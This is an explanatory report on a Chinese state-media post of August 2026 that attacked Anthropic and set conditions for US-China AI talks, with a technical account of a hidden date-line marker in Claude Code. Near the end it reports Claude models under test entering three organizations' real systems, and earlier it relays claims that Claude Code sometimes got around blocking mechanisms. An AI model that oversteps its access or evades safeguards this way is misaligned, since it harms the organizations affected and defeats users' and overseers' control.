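# China's conditions for AI talks with the United States and its accusations against Anthropic, August 2026

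## The planned talks, the account and the company

On 30 August 2026, as China and the United States were preparing official talks on artificial intelligence, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) published a WeChat article titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. It said that for the talks to become substantive, the two sides would have to draw the line between real security threats and technological competition together, and Washington would first have to prove that its safety rules bind its own AI companies. It also accused Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, of covert monitoring and overreach. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) treated the post as China laying out its terms, and noted that Beijing often uses the account to signal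 official thinking. Neither Anthropic nor the US State Department immediately answered Bloomberg's requests for comment.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in May

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. He and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but few details of the agreement are public. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", meaning limits on what AI systems may do and who may use them. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, briefly confirmed the agreement at a daily press conference on 19 May, saying that the leaders had had "constructive exchanges" and that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Xi-Trump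 Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a review of the summit from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that neither government had fully disclosed the arrangements or the agenda.

The two countries had held AI talks once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Joe Biden met Xi in California in November 2023. The White House sent a delegation under Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department to exchange views on AI risk and safety (White House, 2024). That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks took place. According to the Fudan researchers, the channel came to a standstill after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

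Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters before the 2026 summit that Beijing had used the Biden-era talks in Geneva mainly to gather information about the United States. She said it had often sent foreign ministry staff who lacked technical knowledge of AI. Axios reported her remarks in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Hart still favoured engagement, but her complaint explains why the choice of delegates mattered to how Washington would judge the next round.

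Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest statement of American aims in an interview with CNBC during the summit. He wanted a protocol of best practices that would keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", which in practice means criminals and terrorists. A new Anthropic model, Mythos, had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. TechCentral reported on 14 May that Bessent also said he did not think the two countries would be having the discussion if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan researchers thought the emphasis on criminals gave both governments a shared threat and steered the talks away from military rivalry, but they took the remark about values as a bid to write global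 rules.

Chinese officials were less specific about what they wanted. Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made more practical proposals in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*: expert discussions of the risks of advanced models, better channels for communicating about major AI incidents, and joint work on how to evaluate and test systems for safety. An American negotiator could have accepted most of these, but chips were a harder issue. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Fudan researchers called the chip issue the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in any AI dialogue. Bessent's protocol did not cover chips, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said during the summit that export controls were "not a major topic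 of discussion".

On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to the United States on the 24th, and that Bessent would lead the American side. The dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, as Quartz (2026) noted in its summary of the report. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

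A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the class has no fixed threshold and its members change every few months. Bessent described China as "substantially behind" in AI. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which the Fudan researchers cite, put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between pairs of answers. Depending on the threshold, a rule for frontier models would fall on companies in both countries or, if the threshold were slightly higher, almost entirely on American ones.

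Plans for the talks were still incomplete in late August. The Hoover Institution's digest of China technology news lists a *South China Morning Post* headline of 19 August reporting that "basic details" of the talks remained uncertain. Bloomberg reported on 31 August that nobody had announced a date, and that Chinese officials had still been asking about the agenda in July, partly so that they could decide whom to send. The post appeared less than four weeks before Xi's visit, when a public demand could still influence the agenda. The timing is equally consistent with preparing Chinese readers for talks that might fail or never take place.

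### Who runs Yuyuan Tantian

Yuyuan Tantian started in the spring of 2019, during the first US-China trade war, and takes its name from Yuyuantan Park, across from CCTV's headquarters in Beijing. Its ownership was hidden at first. According to the encyclopedia article *Yuyuan Tantian*, whoever wrote its early posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, claimed to be "a female PhD in economics". In August 2019 Sun Yusheng, a deputy director of China Media Group, confirmed that the group had created the account.

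China Media Group, CCTV's parent, is a ministry-level state institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. It answers to the Communist Party's Central Publicity Department, and its president, Shen Haixiong, is also a deputy head of that department. State Media Monitor's *China Media Group* lists "guiding public opinion" among the group's statutory functions. Qian Wei, who directs the group's news and new media centre, has described accounts like Yuyuan Tantian as "light cavalry" in the contest for public opinion.

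Yuyuan Tantian's ownership is settled, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone senior approved a particular post. A foreign ministry spokesperson speaks on the record for the government, and other governments can quote the words back later, but nobody in Beijing has to stand behind the account's commentary in the same way. Lu Qiu Luwei, an associate professor at Hong Kong Baptist University, has pointed out that the "small accounts" of Chinese state media have more freedom than official ones, and that officials can quickly cut ties when the information turns out to be wrong. The ambiguity may itself be useful. *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' guide to reading Chinese state media, says the propaganda system has used the *Global Times*, a commercial newspaper under the Party's main daily, to issue deliberately vague signals. The guide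 adds that an attack on a foreign country in the newspaper may or may not reflect the state's intentions. Yuyuan Tantian is closer to the state than the self-financed *Global Times*, but the same caution applies.

The tone also differs. In June 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI a new issue that humanity must face together and "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", China Daily reported. Her wording leaves a negotiator more room than a headline about an American disease does, which is one reason to publish such a headline somewhere other than at a ministry briefing.

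### How two earlier posts turned out

The best-documented case dates from the tariff war of 2025. That spring the United States was charging tariffs of 145 percent on Chinese goods, and China was charging 125 percent on American ones. On 30 April Guo Jiakun said that, as far as he knew, the two countries were not negotiating on tariffs. A day later Yuyuan Tantian, citing anonymous sources, wrote that Washington had approached China through several channels to ask for talks. The account, citing unnamed experts, added that China had no need to talk "before the US takes any substantive action", although there was "no harm at this stage" in contact if the Americans wanted it. Reuters covered the post in a story that The Business Standard ran as *US wants to start tariff talks with China, state media says*.

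On 2 May China's commerce ministry confirmed that American officials had made approaches, which it said it was assessing (Cheng and Zhong, 2025, *China signals potential trade talks with the US for the first time*). On 7 May Beijing announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng would meet Bessent in Switzerland. The two delegations met in Geneva that weekend, and by Sunday 11 May both governments were reporting progress (Clarke, 2025, *China, US hail 'substantial progress' in trade talks*).

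The post was a good sign of China's direction, and it came a day ahead of the ministry. Zichen Wang, a research fellow at a Beijing think tank, had told the *Washington Post* that Yuyuan Tantian and one other blog "have a record of conveying messages out of Beijing", and he reprinted the remark in *Henry Huiyao Wang on China-U.S. Trade Talk*. But the post was a poor guide to China's terms. Fortune (2025) reported on 7 May, after the meeting had been arranged, that both headline tariffs were still in force. In a Bloomberg Television interview after the announcement, the think tank's president, Henry Huiyao Wang, counted American exemptions for phones and computers as some de-escalation already. Trump had granted those in April, before the post appeared, so they can hardly be the action the account said China was waiting for. When a presenter asked whether Beijing had lowered the bar, Henry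 Wang replied with proposals for tariff cuts that the two sides could still make. China went to Geneva with its published condition unmet, or met only on a very generous reading.

The second case concerns the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. On 10 August 2025 Yuyuan Tantian published an article on WeChat that called the chip a security concern, outdated and bad for the environment. It concluded that "as consumers, we certainly have the option not to buy it", as quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). This time the account followed official action. China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia ten days earlier, on 31 July, over fears that the chips could be tracked, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

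The closing hint about not buying fit what came later. By late May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the more powerful H200, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any to them. The Fudan researchers attribute this partly to China's own caution and partly to American licensing terms. The evidence is loose, since it involves a different chip nine months later and more than one cause.

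Two cases are too few to show how often the account's posts predict policy, and the selection is biased because journalists go back to the posts that came before something important and forget the rest. Reuters warned in its tariff story that Yuyuan Tantian was not among China's most authoritative outlets, and that the *Global Times* had more often been first to report Beijing's next steps on trade. The tariff episode is the closer parallel to August 2026, because there too the account attached a precondition to talks that both governments had reasons to want. Judging by that precedent, the post of 30 August was decent evidence of the arguments Beijing wanted in circulation before the talks, but much weaker evidence that China would stay away if Washington ignored them.

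### The People's Daily commentary of 1 June

The idea that AI talks would come with conditions had appeared three months earlier in a more authoritative source, the Communist Party's own newspaper, the *People's Daily*. A commentary published there on 1 June 2026 described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and argued that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain". It also accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and of turning AI into a weapon through investment restrictions, chip export controls and curbs on cloud computing. Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, counted the commentary among Beijing's clearest accounts yet of where AI fits in the relationship, and noted that the two governments were framing the planned dialogue differently. The consultancy Trivium China gave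 its own reading in the headline *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

The *People's Daily*'s conditions were implicit and concerned how the American government treats Chinese companies. Washington could satisfy them only by loosening export controls. Yuyuan Tantian's conditions of 30 August were explicit, and the second concerned how the American government regulates, or fails to regulate, its own companies. A serious set of rules for American AI companies would largely meet that demand without any chip sales.

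Between the two dates, Chinese state media shifted some of their criticism from Washington to companies. On 10 June Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), attacked a policy paper that Anthropic had released on 14 May, during Trump's visit. The paper described two possible futures for 2028. In one, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and dominates the writing of AI rules. The paper urged Washington to adopt tougher measures to bring this about. The newspaper found the timing inexplicable because the two presidents were then discussing cooperation. On 25 June People's Daily Online (2026) complained that "some US institutions, technology companies and political figures" were erecting barriers to cooperation despite the agreement in May. State media had already criticised Anthropic before Yuyuan Tantian named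 it in a headline.

### Anthropic and its models

Anthropic is a private company and one of the leading AI developers in the United States. Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), called it the world's most valuable startup and the most isolated of the AI leaders, as it headed for a stock market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars. Its main products are the Claude models, which answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks for users. Its programming tool, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, write code and execute commands. It sends text to a Claude model on remote servers to determine its next step. A tool with that much access can do more harm than a chatbot in a browser if it misbehaves. Claude Code also has many users. Yuyuan Tantian reported, without naming the survey, that 39 percent of developers worldwide and 47 percent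 in the United States used it at work from May to July 2026.

Chen reported for Reuters on the eve of the Beijing summit that Anthropic had given only selected users early access to a preview of Mythos, the model that alarmed the banks, and that China was not among them. Chinese officials were growing anxious that someone might use the model against their country. On 12 June the US Commerce Department went further and required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

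In 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing US national security, though Bloomberg found that the ban had not effectively stopped them. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which can be much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of gaining access to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba had not responded to the accusation when Bloomberg wrote about the post. The White House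 took up the general complaint in a memorandum before the May summit, alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based principally in China.

None of this makes Anthropic an arm of the American government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company to the Pentagon on the day it published the February accusations and demanded that it remove Claude's safety restrictions to allow unrestricted military use. Days later Trump barred it from federal contracts, as ChinaTalk recounted in *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. By May Bessent was calling Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners". When Yuyuan Tantian, writing about Anthropic, described American control over AI as an order "partly defined by American companies", the company had in the same year both lobbied Washington for tougher policy on China and fought with Washington over its own products.

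The second condition involves a third-party audit, which is an examination of a company's systems or conduct by an independent body. For a tool like Claude Code, an auditor might read the program's source code, record what it sends over the network, and compare both with what the company tells its users. How much the audit proves depends on who picks the auditor, how much the auditor is allowed to see, and whether the company can withhold the findings.

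## What the post said

Most of Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) is an account of Anthropic's ideals, products and lobbying. The two conditions for talks come only in the last part, but they depend on that account because Anthropic is the writer's main evidence that Washington does not police its own side.

A copy of the post on the Chinese news site ifeng.com is time-stamped 12:41 Beijing time on 30 August, shortly after midnight in Washington. Some reports date the post 31 August, the day Bloomberg published its story, but Bloomberg called it a "Sunday post", and Sunday was the 30th. The anonymous writer appears only as Tanzhu (谭主), the account's house persona.

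### From ideals to a "backdoor"

The article opens with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who once said that the world would become "stunningly beautiful" if powerful AI developed in the right direction. The wording is from the English version of Yuyuan Tantian (2026), which ChatGPT translated and the newsletter Sinocism edited. Amodei foresaw cures for most diseases, lifespans twice as long and an end to poverty. The writer does not name the source, but it is probably Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which the *'Anthropic' directory* on gwern.net dates to 2024.

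Yuyuan Tantian then says that Anthropic is doing well: Claude models hold the top three places on "mainstream" international rankings, developers everywhere use Claude Code, and the company is preparing the largest stock market listing in history. It also cites unnamed foreign media reports that Anthropic would tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion.

The writer says the public response to Amodei has been very different. Americans worried about AI are turning against Anthropic, and intellectuals suspect the technology giants of monopoly. The post adds that China's industry ministry warned "more than a month ago" that Claude Code contained a serious backdoor risk, because it could send users' region and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. AFP (2026) dates that warning to Wednesday 8 July and reports Anthropic's answer that the mechanism was a measure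 against abuse. Yuyuan Tantian omits that answer and asks how a company convinced that it is saving humanity became a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

The post blames the ideals themselves. A group of core OpenAI employees left in 2020 to found Anthropic, sure that they understood better than others how AI should develop. Building the most advanced models takes enormous sums of money and a great many users. According to the writer, Anthropic therefore treats every interaction and every line of code as material for improving its models. The writer asks sarcastically whether collecting a little data or bypassing a little consent matters next to humanity's ultimate ideal.

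No document or former employee supports this account of Anthropic's motives. The writer infers the motives from Amodei's public optimism and the complaints about Claude Code, then uses those motives to explain the same complaints. Someone could accept every technical complaint and still think the cause was haste or a badly judged attempt to stop abuse.

### The charges against Claude Code

The writer looked for complaints on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. In January 2026 a developer outside China checked his proxy logs, which record a program's network traffic, and found that Claude Code was contacting a website every few seconds. Anthropic had not explained what the site collected or why, and his report on GitHub received no substantive reply. Other developers noticed that before the user had formally authorised a visit to a website, Claude Code sent the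 site's domain name to Anthropic's servers. Some found that it occasionally bypassed certain blocking mechanisms. The writer concludes from these reports that Anthropic wants its model "to monitor, to see everything".

Yuyuan Tantian considers it a more serious problem that Claude Code makes decisions for the user. Anthropic offers a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which lets the tool act without asking the user to confirm. In March 2026 the company added an "auto mode", in which a built-in classifier judges how risky an action is and decides whether to allow it. The writer says this mode has been on by default since 14 August.

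The writer also cites Anthropic's documentation as stating that the tool itself enforces the permission rules and that prompts cannot change what it allows or forbids. This appears to describe a safeguard, and the writer does not explain why it is among the charges. Perhaps the writer means that a user who dislikes a new setting cannot undo it by giving Claude an instruction.

The charges differ in how much the user knew and chose. The network requests allegedly happened without the user's knowledge, whereas a user must turn on the "dangerously" setting, and its name is a warning. Auto mode falls between the two if it is on by default, because a user may never have chosen it. Yuyuan Tantian treats them all as one progression in which the user steps back each time and the system steps forward.

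### Washington's retreat and Anthropic's politics

The writer finds it "more frightening" that nobody stopped Anthropic. They argue that the American government should be the firmest guardian of safety boundaries but keeps giving way. The example is a 2026 executive order on innovation and security in advanced AI, which was meant to let the government check frontier models before release. According to the writer, successive drafts cut the government's access before release from 90 days to 30, and the final text repeatedly described participation as voluntary.

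The phrase "American disease" appears only in the headline. The article comes closest to explaining it when the writer claims that Amodei's saviour complex hides a desire for control, and that American institutions feed this desire. In the writer's account, the government loosens its rules to preserve technological dominance, and investors grant a "moral exemption" in return for profit. The writer calls the result "closed-source America", a play on the contrast with China's openly available models, and later calls Anthropic a monster raised on the American road.

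Yuyuan Tantian concedes that Anthropic can delete a backdoor and change a permission setting, but says the real problem lies far outside the technology. So fixing Claude Code would not answer the article's main complaint, which is about who gets to define the safety boundaries of frontier models.

The writer cites a long essay by Amodei, probably the one used in the opening, as evidence that Anthropic wants that power for itself. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies control the AI supply chain and limit its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would gain a military advantage from AI and use the technology's benefits to attract other countries. He said this would require extremely close cooperation between private AI companies and governments. The writer compares the plan with the views of Alexander Karp, chief executive of the American defence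 software company Palantir, who argued in a book that Silicon Valley should return to national defence.

The article then describes Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, which used Claude Code for intelligence analysis, modelling, operational planning and cyber operations. The two sides fell out over who controlled the system. The Pentagon expected it to follow government orders, while Anthropic wanted to keep its own judgement about safety. According to Yuyuan Tantian, Anthropic "did not withdraw" after this but switched to shaping the rules. It spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it gave $40 million to an organisation concerned with regulating AI risk. The article does not mention that Trump had barred the company from federal contracts, and this omission makes the move into lobbying look more voluntary than it was.

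Yuyuan Tantian faults Washington for regulating too little but also faults Anthropic for paying a group that works on regulation, and the two criticisms are in tension. The post resolves this by treating the content of the rules as less important than who writes them. It says that some of the money from the stock market listing will go towards buying the "power to define" which models are dangerous and when a government should keep them off the market. But the post does not describe a rule that Anthropic has supported and show how it would harm competitors. Without such an example, the lobbying figures prove only that the company wants influence.

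Yuyuan Tantian considers Anthropic's financial interests, but also accepts that the company "sincerely believes" that it is right and that its safety standards should be the world's. The article calls this lack of doubt the greatest danger. By contrast, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found that political analysts in Beijing tend to explain American technology leaders by their balance sheets and by opinion polls, and often miss how wholehearted their convictions are.

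### The narrowing gap with Chinese models

The writer then says that Anthropic is in a hurry because delay hurts it. He or she cites the small gap that Stanford measured between the best American and Chinese models, and says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google are negotiating with the Chinese company Moonshot to offer its Kimi K3 model on their American cloud services. Chinese models are cheap, and their developers publish them for others to run, so customers can more easily replace an expensive American model.

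This supports the first condition, because it is harder to call a Chinese model a national security threat while the largest American cloud companies are trying to sell it. But Moonshot is one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February, and the article never mentions distillation, which is Anthropic's main complaint against its Chinese competitors.

The preference for open models in China extends well beyond state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Zhang reports that the post went viral and that Chinese technologists overwhelmingly supported it. Nothing indicates that Liu was following Yuyuan Tantian.

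### The first condition

The writer asks who may define the boundaries and says that later negotiations "have no meaning" unless the two sides resolve this question reasonably. The writer then gives two principles, the first of which is that one "must distinguish what is a real security threat" from what is only technological competition.

In support of this principle, the writer complains that the United States labels cheaper and more open Chinese models as security threats, and regards this as a slide from competition into blockade. The post cites Anthropic's different treatment of users in different regions as the example. It argues that if one American company has the power to define what is safe, its competitors will always be judged unsafe. The writer wants a scientific definition that both sides can accept, and objects to any country or company announcing one alone.

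In the article's most cooperative passage, Yuyuan Tantian says that capabilities that could cause serious harm "can be jointly tested and jointly restricted", while ordinary research and commercial use should be free from "secret interference". It says the participating parties must draw the line together. This offer leaves room for an agreement that would limit Chinese models as well as American ones.

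The offer is too vague to be usable. The writer does not name any dangerous capabilities, say who would run the tests, or say whether Chinese developers would have to hand over unreleased models. Both governments could easily agree that a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon is dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because banks can use it to repair their systems and an army can use it to attack someone else's.

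Xi had already called in July for AI to stay under human control while opposing "overstretching the national security concept", according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). The first condition applies that position to the planned talks, so it probably reflects official thinking whether or not anyone senior approved the article.

### The second condition

The second principle is that if the United States wants to talk about rules, it must "first prove that the rules work equally" on its own side. The writer says unnamed people on the American side were already discussing how to get China to restrict "AI models with dangerous capabilities". The writer asks whether Washington should not do the following before it asks China to limit releases and disclose risks.

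- investigate American companies
- publish the purpose, scope and rules of their identification mechanisms, meaning the methods they use to work out who or where a user is
- accept third-party audits

In Chinese, these demands form a single rhetorical question with the United States as its grammatical subject. Taken literally, the question is about the American government accepting the audits, but the context makes it much more likely that the companies would accept them. The article mentions an identification mechanism without describing it in detail, though the phrase fits the ministry's warning about region and identity markers.

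The writer then repeats the main charges, arguing that American talk of safety boundaries is "empty words" if American companies can send back data without users' knowledge, skip permission checks and turn on automatic decisions by default while their government stays silent.

The demand is reasonable in principle. A government that wants another country to restrict its companies should be willing to restrict its own, and outside inspection would give both sides firmer evidence than assurances. But the writer does not offer to open Chinese companies to the same audits. The post also does not make clear what would satisfy the demand. Washington might publish an explanation of one mechanism, commission an audit of one company or pass a law, and Beijing could accept any of these as proof or reject them all.

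### How firm the conditions are

The post closes by saying that the two countries "might" enter substantive discussion only after the United States has proved that safety rules work equally on its own model companies. The Chinese construction (只有……才可能) makes American proof necessary without promising that it will be enough. Officials could still meet, exchange complaints and settle an agenda without breaking the condition, since none of that need count as "substantive". A person involved on the Chinese side later described the first exchange in much the same way to Yuyuan Tantian for *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), saying that the two countries mainly set out their attitudes and concerns and left specific problems for November.

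Bloomberg summarised the second condition as a demand that Washington first show that the "same safety, disclosure and audit rules" bind American AI companies. This is fair for a news story, but it simplifies the original. "Same" could suggest that American companies must follow Chinese rules, or that both countries must share a common code. In the Chinese text, 同样 ("equally") describes how well the rules work on American companies, and the rules are those Washington wants China to accept. The closing sentence also mentions only safety rules, while disclosure and audits come from the earlier rhetorical question, so it is unclear whether China would insist on them.

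Bloomberg's translation is slightly harsher than the Chinese where it describes American "control" as an attempt to "make China accept" an order partly defined by American companies. The original says the United States hopes (希望) China will accept it. The translation is milder where it says American frontier models are developing in a "distorted" direction. The Chinese word, 畸形, also means a physical deformity, which fits an article about a disease.

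English translations also have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word 安全, which means both. Translators usually write "security threats" in the first condition and "safety rules" in the second, which makes them look like separate subjects, one for defence officials and the other for engineers. Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western AI safety organisations, told Yuyuan Tantian in its October article that this difference in vocabulary causes misunderstanding between the two countries. A Chinese reader of the August post sees the same word throughout, and can more easily see an unexplained data transfer and a dangerous model as parts of the same problem.

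### The evidence in the post

The copy of the article on ifeng.com has no links, and the article identifies few of its sources. The table lists the article's main factual charges and the support the writer offers for each.

| Charge | Evidence in the post |
|---|---|
| Claude Code could send users' region and identity markers to remote servers without consent | The industry ministry's warning; no code or version numbers |
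| Anthropic treats every interaction and line of code as material for improving its models | None |
| Claude Code contacted a website every few seconds, and Anthropic did not explain why | One unnamed developer's proxy logs and GitHub report from January 2026; the website is not named |
| Claude Code sends website domains to Anthropic before the user authorises a visit | Unnamed developers; no date |
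| Claude Code sometimes gets around blocking mechanisms | Unnamed developers; no mechanism identified |
| Claude Code can act without asking for permission | The name of the setting, "dangerously-skip-permissions" |
| Auto mode decides permissions for the user and is on by default | A launch month, March 2026, and a start date for the default, 14 August; no document cited |
| Washington weakened its checks on frontier models | The name of the executive order, the cut from 90 days to 30 and the stress on voluntary participation |
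| Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to control AI | A summary of an essay, without its title, and a short quotation |
| The Pentagon used Claude Code for intelligence and operational planning | None |
| Anthropic is buying influence over AI rules | A comparison of lobbying totals and a $40 million payment; no source, and the recipient is not named |
| The United States labels cheaper, more open Chinese models as security threats | No official statement or document |
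| Anthropic presents commercial competition as a security matter | Its different treatment of users by region; no details |

Anyone can look up the named setting, the executive order and the ministry's warning. The developers' complaints are harder to trace because the writer doesn't give names or report numbers. The article's argument depends most on its charges about motive, which are the hardest to test.

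The post does not mention the three intrusions, in which Claude models under test entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had disclosed them a month earlier, so the writer could have used them, and they would have made a more alarming example than a permission setting. The post does not mention Mythos either. Bloomberg discussed Chinese officials' fears of that model in the same story that covered the post, but it drew on its own earlier reporting.

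### The first responses

Anthropic and the State Department did not initially answer Bloomberg's questions, but this means little because Bloomberg sent them outside American office hours. Neither appears to have responded publicly to the post since.

China's foreign ministry did not address the conditions either. Its published transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on August 31, 2026* (2026), contains nothing about the post or the AI talks, although a Bloomberg reporter asked about trade with the United States. A week later, a journalist asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, to confirm that talks would take place within weeks and to say what China expected from them. She replied only that the two countries were in communication on AI, according to Li's *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). The ministry criticised Amodei on 14 September, but in response to his new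 call for Washington to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, read the post more as a warning that safety talks could become another way to contain China than as a list of terms. That interpretation fits the first condition well but leaves out the second. She also thought Beijing should ask more of its own industry before helping to set global rules. She cited figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model release in the past year.

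## The hidden marker in Claude Code and the ministry's warning

The charge about region and identity markers is the easiest in the post to check, because anyone can download Claude Code and take it apart. Yuyuan Tantian took the charge from a warning that NVDB, the vulnerability database of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued on 8 July 2026. Several developers had already published the relevant code. It did contain a deliberately hidden signal, but the signal carried much less information than the ministry's wording suggests.

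### How the marker worked

Along with the user's request, Claude Code sends a Claude model a system prompt, a block of background text that the user does not normally see. One line of this text gives the current date. By default, Claude Code sends everything directly to Anthropic's server at api.anthropic.com, but a user can send it elsewhere by changing a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. Companies do this to route their AI traffic through their own gateway, where they can control spending and keep logs. Customers of unofficial resellers do so to connect to the reseller's server, which can pass their requests on to Anthropic.

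The marker depended on this setting. A developer who writes under the name Thereallo, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, printed the relevant functions from version 2.1.196. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) They worked as follows:

1. Claude Code read the setting. If it was empty or pointed to api.anthropic.com, the check stopped there and the date line stayed normal.
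2. If it pointed anywhere else, Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two zones of mainland China.
3. It compared the gateway's hostname, the part of a web address that names the server, with a list of domains. It also searched the hostname for the names of Chinese AI labs and their services.
4. It wrote the date line with punctuation that depended on the results.

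Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries in the domain list. The first is "cn", so any hostname ending in .cn matched. The list then covers large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, followed by services with names like claude-opus.top and anyrouter.top, which look like unofficial routes to Claude. The other list has 11 keywords, including "deepseek", "moonshot", "zhipu" and "xaminim", which is "minimax" spelled backwards.

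Anthropic had disguised both lists, so someone searching the program for "baidu" would have found nothing. It combined each character's numerical code with the number 91 using an operation called XOR, which turns "cn" into "85" and, when repeated, turns "85" back into "cn". It then used base64 to rewrite the result as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Neither step is serious encryption, and Thereallo and Schmalbach both undid them.

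The time zone decided how Claude Code separated the parts of the date, with slashes for the two Chinese zones and hyphens for all others. The hostname decided which of four almost identical characters stood in the word "Today's":

| Result of the hostname check | Character | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| No match | ' | U+0027 |
| Domain list only | ’ | U+2019 |
| Keyword list only | ʼ | U+02BC |
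| Both lists | ʹ | U+02B9 |

The first line below is unmarked, and the second is the one Schmalbach's reproduction produced for a computer set to Shanghai time with deepseek.cn as its gateway. That hostname matches both lists because it ends in .cn and contains "deepseek".

```
Today's date is 2026-06-30.
Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.
```

Four apostrophes and two separators make eight combinations, enough to encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the gateway is on the domain list, whether its name contains a keyword, and whether the computer is on Chinese time. One combination is the ordinary date line, so a user in Berlin whose company gateway matched neither list sent the same text as someone connected directly to Anthropic. The marker could not show which of the 147 domains had matched.

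The marked line went first to the gateway, and Anthropic could see it only if the gateway passed on the whole prompt. Schmalbach did not record live traffic and so did not claim that it always did. Several programmers on the forum Hacker News asked why Anthropic would look for "deepseek" in a hostname when requests to DeepSeek's own models would never reach Anthropic. Others suggested that a lab might run a gateway that forwarded requests to Claude, with the marker included, and kept the answers for training.

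Schmalbach found that the code did not look up the user's IP address or check for VPN software. A VPN carries a computer's traffic through another network, often to make the user appear to be in a different country. An engineer in Shanghai who used a VPN to reach Anthropic's normal address sent an unmarked date line. Some reports described the trigger as using a proxy, which could wrongly suggest that anyone on a VPN was affected.

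### Discovery, affected versions and removal

Two people published the discovery at almost the same time, at the end of June. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits Reddit user LegitMichel777, while *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) credits Thereallo. Security researcher Adnane Khan then found the same mechanism in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and judged the report "verified true in every material particular", according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*.

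Schmalbach's comparison shows that the marker first appeared in version 2.1.91. The date line was plain text in 2.1.90, and in 2.1.91 Anthropic replaced it with a call to the function that chose the punctuation. Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April without mentioning the change in the release notes, and the marker was in the public version of Claude Code for about three months before anyone wrote about it.

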